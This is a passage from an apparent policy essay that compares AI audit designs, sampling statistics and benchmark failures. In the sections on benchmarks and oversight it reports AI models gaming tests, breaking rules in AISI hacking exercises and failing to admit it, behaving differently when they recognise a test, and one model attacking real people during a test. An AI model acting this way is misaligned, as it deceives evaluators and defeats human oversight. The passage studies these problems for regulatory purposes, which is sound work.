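As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these laws and proposals turns a sample of findings into a score that triggers intervention at a set threshold. Under them, nobody would assign points to Wexcombe's three late tests, weight them by severity, or compare the total with other developers' totals. Among the older schemes, bank supervision is the closest, but even bank examiners have to turn their judgment into a number.

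The proposals use three kinds of verdict. An auditor can find whether a company followed its framework. An assessor can judge whether safeguards are adequate or a model meets a standard. The third verdict is that a disaster is imminent, which the FRONTIER Act would require for an emergency order. The next table sets out the main federal proposals and the accord.

| | Who checks | What they check | What can follow |
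|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | a third party that the developer hires | whether the developer follows its own framework | fines |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | a licensed organisation that the developer hires | whether safeguards make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | corrections; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act draft | government evaluators inside the company | whether models meet government standards | the Commerce Secretary can block release |
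| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | advanced models before release | no release without approval |
| Anthropic's draft | registered evaluators whom the developer may pay | the developer and its models, regularly | a judge can halt a model if the risk is imminent |
| White House accord | an auditor that the company hires | model safety | review by the company's board |

Some proposals would let the government act on incidents instead of audits. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The bill responded to an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident, because the breach began inside one of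 OpenAI's own tests, with an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act's official summary also does not specify how long a bad finding would count. Audits would be annual and the published reports would be dated, so anyone could look up an old failure, but the summary does not require a regulator to take it into account. Minor breaches would not add up as a trucking company's violations do, so a developer with one every year might never face more than a fine, unless an assessor decided that the breaches together amounted to inadequate safeguards.

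## How a sampled score for AI developers would compare

None of the current bills on AI would give a developer a score, but AI models already get scores from tests run by companies and outsiders. A regulator that based a rating on those tests would take on their faults. A company may have gamed a test. The answers may have leaked into the model's training data, sometimes by accident, which researchers call contamination. Or the model may act differently because it is being tested. These problems need different remedies, but they can produce scores that look the same.

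### Picking the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each opponent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests for *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4.

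Choosing the best of many tries raises a score even if every version is equally good. As an experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 20 points too high.

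In its reply, Arena said that the two copies differed by no more than ordinary noise and that any company could test as many versions as it liked, as long as Arena had capacity. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to 100 points, but Arena pointed out that those gains depend on how much they assumed the versions vary. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on it. Arena's estimate seems closer for a model that has been public for a while. Singh and colleagues' concern applies mostly to launch day, when companies and the press watch the ranking most closely.

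Companies always have several candidate models to choose from, and using a test to choose the best is legitimate. The practice becomes gaming when the published score overstates how well the released product performs. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private testing, but it now marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. A company that gets a score shortly before release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

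Singh and colleagues also found signs of teaching to the test. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that the related test uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold on the site itself.

### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real bugs in public software projects a model can fix, and AI developers long used it to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

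The first reason was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI checked 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as rejecting correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that failed these but solved all the rest would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems accounted for much of the gap to a perfect score.

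The second reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code, so contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original solutions or the exact wording of some problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer test called SWE-Bench Pro instead. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct work, and others accept incomplete work. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it.

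Answers can also leak while a test is running. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) covers a test of how well models find obscure facts online. Some of the test's answers have appeared in papers and blog posts, where a model can come across them in a search. But in some runs the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers, so accidentally finding published answers does not explain those results.

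### When the product notices the inspection

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with set rules, running each model 475 times. The models tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being told to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The more capable models did not try more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends a lot on how companies train their models. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the software that looks for violations misses some.

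Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds that AISI does not think the models are trying to deceive anyone. Even so, when researchers asked afterwards, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. A regulator that relied on a model's own account would be using particularly poor self-reported data.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem for a safety score. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models get more capable.

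Later system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, describe the same trend. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that the card hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

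One rough measurement comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version (57% without it, 53% with it). This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it tentative.

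A nursing home that adds staff on inspection day shows a similar pattern, but its managers choose to do it. An AI company may not want its model to act differently under test, and may not know that it does. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more often than its researchers can tell. Surprise visits to the company would not solve this, just as they would not have caught Volkswagen's software.

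Failed tests are still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people during an AISI test. In later simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

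A safety score for AI developers should not let passes cancel out failures. In FMCSA's formula for driving hours, clean inspections pull a trucking company's score down towards zero, the best score. That is reasonable because a log is missing whether or not the driver knows about the inspection. If a model passes 50 tests that it recognised as tests, the passes are much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

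### Feature by feature

The established schemes also rely on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

| | Established schemes | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | about 764,000 trucking and bus companies; 95 reactors | roughly five at the frontier |
| Harm to test the score against | thousands of crashes, falls and deaths | no run of catastrophes to count |
| How long a checked item stays useful | often decades; the bank rating framework dates from 1996 | months for many tests of models, longer for rules on who decides |
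| What a finding is about | a firm, or something it runs | a model, a decision or the whole company |
| Who can notice the inspection | the staff | the staff and the model |
| Records the firm does not control | hospital bills, police crash reports | few, such as bills from cloud computing providers |

Scoring AI developers relative to each other would make little sense because there are so few of them. If a regulator ranked five developers on a scale from 0 to 100, they would get 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and one company's improvement could change another's score by 25 points. If the regulator acted on the worst fifth, it would always act on exactly one company, even if all five were excellent or all five were reckless. FMCSA considered 1,963 motorcoach companies too few for stable rankings.

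Ranks also don't show how far apart firms are. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked US agencies by how relevant their work is to regulating AI. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Reserve both rounded to the 100th percentile, although the EPA's score was nearly twice the Federal Reserve's. A score for AI developers would have to be absolute, like the NRC's colours.

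Validating a score for AI developers would be close to impossible with only five of them, whereas FMCSA could test its scores on 278,318 carriers. If two of the five were careless and each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the other three each had a 1% chance, there would be about an even chance of no catastrophe in ten years. If one did happen, the chance that a careless developer had caused it would be only 57%.

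A regulator could use lesser incidents instead, as the NRC does when it counts emergency shutdowns, but it would first need to define an incident. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it is still not settled which ones are serious enough to report. The NRC can also estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of an accident, but according to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system.

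Regulators also revise their scores slowly. FMCSA's approved redesign still hasn't launched after two years. SWE-Bench Pro went from too hard for the best models to mostly solved in about eight months. Items about a company's decisions, such as whether it tests each model before staff use it, would last longer than benchmarks.

It is unclear how long findings should count towards the score, because some are about models and others are about the company. Wexcombe, the invented developer, let staff use three new models before testing whether they could help with biological weapons. If it retires those models, a finding about their behaviour seems to stop mattering, unless Wexcombe built their successors from them. The finding that Wexcombe broke its own rule should outlast the models. A 24-month window like FMCSA's would be long for the finding about the models, since Wexcombe builds 12 a year.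 It might be too short for the finding about the company if nobody has checked that Wexcombe now tests on time. The NRC's rule, under which a finding counts until the operator passes a follow-up inspection, would suit company findings better.

### Sixty clean decisions

Suppose Wexcombe keeps a log of its safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, relax a safeguard or give staff access to a new system. The log has 2,000 entries from the past year. An auditor reads 60 at random, checks each against Wexcombe's own policy and finds no violations.

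Because the sample is clean, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are faulty. That rules out a company that ignores its policy most of the time, but there could still be about 95 faulty decisions.

It also says little about rare, serious faults. If two of the 2,000 decisions were grave mistakes, the chance that at least one was among her 60 is only 6%. And some faults could not turn up however many entries she read:

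- decisions that nobody logged
- entries that misdescribe what happened
- a policy that is too weak, or so vague that no decision could break it
- anything that has changed since she drew the sample

**Risk-weighted sampling.** Suppose 100 of the entries concern the most dangerous matters, and both grave mistakes are among them. If the auditor takes 40 of her 60 entries from that group, her chance of finding at least one mistake rises from 6% to 64%. But she learns less about routine decisions, because from 20 clean entries she can conclude only that fewer than about 14% are faulty. The method also depends on who classifies the entries. If Wexcombe has filed one of the two mistakes as routine, the auditor's chance falls to 41%.

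**Unannounced sampling.** Surprise gives Wexcombe a reason to keep proper records all year, as unpredictable inspections do with nursing homes, but it doesn't change the 6%. If nobody can alter an entry after writing it, the auditor can sample any week of the past year and has less need of surprise. She still needs it to check things that leave no record, such as whether the engineers who are supposed to watch a system are at their desks.

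An AI system could read all 2,000 entries. Suppose 40 are faulty, including the two grave ones, and the software catches 80% of faulty entries and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. It would flag about 71 entries, 32 of them faulty, and reading them all would take the auditor about a fifth longer than reading 60. If the software's misses were independent, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the two grave mistakes. The misses might not be independent, since the software would probably miss both if they were written up in the same reassuring way.

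Software can check both what people write and what AI systems do. AISI already uses an AI monitor alongside human reviewers to catch rule-breaking in its tests. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

None of these methods can find a decision that nobody logged. For that, the auditor needs to start from another source. Researchers did this with nursing homes, starting from hospital bills for falls and checking whether the homes had reported them. Large training runs use a lot of computing power, so they should appear in a cloud provider's bills. If the bills show 14 large runs and the log covers 12, Wexcombe has two to explain. This check is weaker if the developer owns its data centres, because it then controls both records.

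### Scored audits or resident examiners

The auditor could turn the findings of her periodic audit into a score, and a regulator could do the same at every developer. The main alternative is continuous supervision, in which officials work with one company all year and have the right to see almost any document, sit in on meetings and question staff. The NRC's resident inspectors work this way, and large American banks have had similar supervisors.

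Supporters of scored audits can argue that if every developer faces the same list, outsiders can compare companies, or one company with itself a year earlier. Companies would also know in advance what counts as a failure, which they now mostly decide themselves. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* criticizes Anthropic for gathering data on whether its model has become too dangerous in biology without stating what result would have crossed the line. A fixed score would also limit officials' discretion, making it harder to go easy on a favourite company or punish one the government dislikes.

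Scored audits have problems with capture, cost and secrecy:

- *Capture.* A company can influence the list of checked items as well as the auditor it pays. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party, which in AI is usually a developer. Her safeguard is open public consultation with reasons for each change, but that takes time, and many AI tests last only months.
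- *Cost.* Good items are expensive to maintain. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers look at each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews for a single programming test.
- *Secrecy.* Published test questions end up in training data. If the auditor keeps them secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, and it took access to the problems to find the flaws in SWE-bench. Companies would also want to keep parts of the results secret. Khan notes that an audit against a company's own framework would not test whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She suggests filing an unredacted copy with the regulator.

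The advantage of resident examiners is that they learn how a company really makes decisions and can ask about things no one thought to put on a list. A company that doesn't know what they will ask next can't safely neglect anything. Examiners are also there when something changes, whereas an annual auditor might hear about a new problem months later, if at all.

The same three objections apply to resident examiners, in different forms:

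- *Capture.* Examiners who spend years with the same people may come to see things their way, or hope to work for them. Their wide discretion makes it hard for anyone else to notice. Florida's restaurant inspectors recorded more violations when they were new to a restaurant, which is some support for moving examiners around. Regulators can also require a gap before an examiner takes a job with a developer, and have one team study the same question at every company.
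- *Cost.* In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At 20 each, five AI developers would need 100 examiners. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied auditing in nine other settings and estimated in 2024 that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough first estimate. The money would be small next to what developers spend. Finding people who understand the models, and whom the developers would not quickly hire away, looks harder.
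- *Secrecy.* Companies are more open with supervisors who keep confidences, so the public sees little of the work and can't tell a strict supervisor from a captured one. The Federal Reserve published its detailed account of how it had supervised Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. Every examiner is also one more person who could leak valuable secrets, though reading sensitive material only on the company's premises reduces that risk.

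On current evidence, the objections to scored audits are more serious where the checks are tests of models, because those tests quickly become less useful and the models may recognise them. Scores are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, where the same items could stay in use for years.

A regulator could combine the two approaches, as the NRC does when it publishes coloured ratings based partly on the work of its resident inspectors. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep audits, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. Stein and colleagues would directly involve public bodies in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, while private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance and security. They based this division on how other industries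 split the work, and did not measure which arrangements prevent the most harm.

Khan points out that the plans for private auditing assume a new industry of assessors, which someone would have to build from scratch. With about five companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent.

### Which remedies would carry over

The NRC's rule that a finding stays open until someone has checked the repair needs neither many firms nor much data, so it should work for AI. Singh and colleagues' proposal to publish every result, with no option to withdraw it, would also work for AI. New York similarly publishes a restaurant's first-visit score even when a second visit sets the grade. If Wexcombe could commission five assessments and show the regulator only the best, its score would have the same flaw as a leaderboard score chosen from several private tests.

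Most of the Gujarat package could also carry over. Five developers could easily pay into a central fund. Repeat checks may be easier than at a factory, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model, while chimney smoke changes by the hour. The two results would still not match perfectly, as the two identical models on Arena showed. Random assignment is harder because it needs a good number of qualified auditors with no ties to the developers. If only two or three exist, each will know it will soon audit the same company again.

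The NRC now gives companies credit for faults they find themselves. I would give AI developers similar credit only if they also had resident examiners. The credit is appealing because developers find many of their own problems first. At a reactor, though, resident inspectors might notice a fault that the operator had kept quiet about. Without resident examiners, an AI company could earn credit for reporting small faults while staying silent about large ones.

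Checking a random subset of items works well for records, since reading one decision doesn't make the others less useful to check. It works less well for tests of models, because a company can train on any test it sees, which makes that test less informative. The regulator would therefore need a large, constantly renewed stock of tests.

Volkswagen's fraud led regulators to test cars on ordinary roads, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of what models do in ordinary use. A model is less likely to treat real work as a test. However, the records contain customers' private information and are far too long for people to read, so examining them depends on automated monitoring, which AISI reports is getting harder. Results would also vary more than in a fixed test, as they do when cars are tested on the road.

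Several remedies depend on large numbers of firms or incidents, which AI does not have. Weighting violations by their link to crashes requires many crashes, and grouping firms with their peers requires many firms. OSHA's lottery showed that inspections prevented injuries because it covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and inspecting three developers out of five would reveal little. A regulator could still randomise within companies, for example by choosing at random which models get a second evaluation team, and then count how often that team finds something the first one missed.
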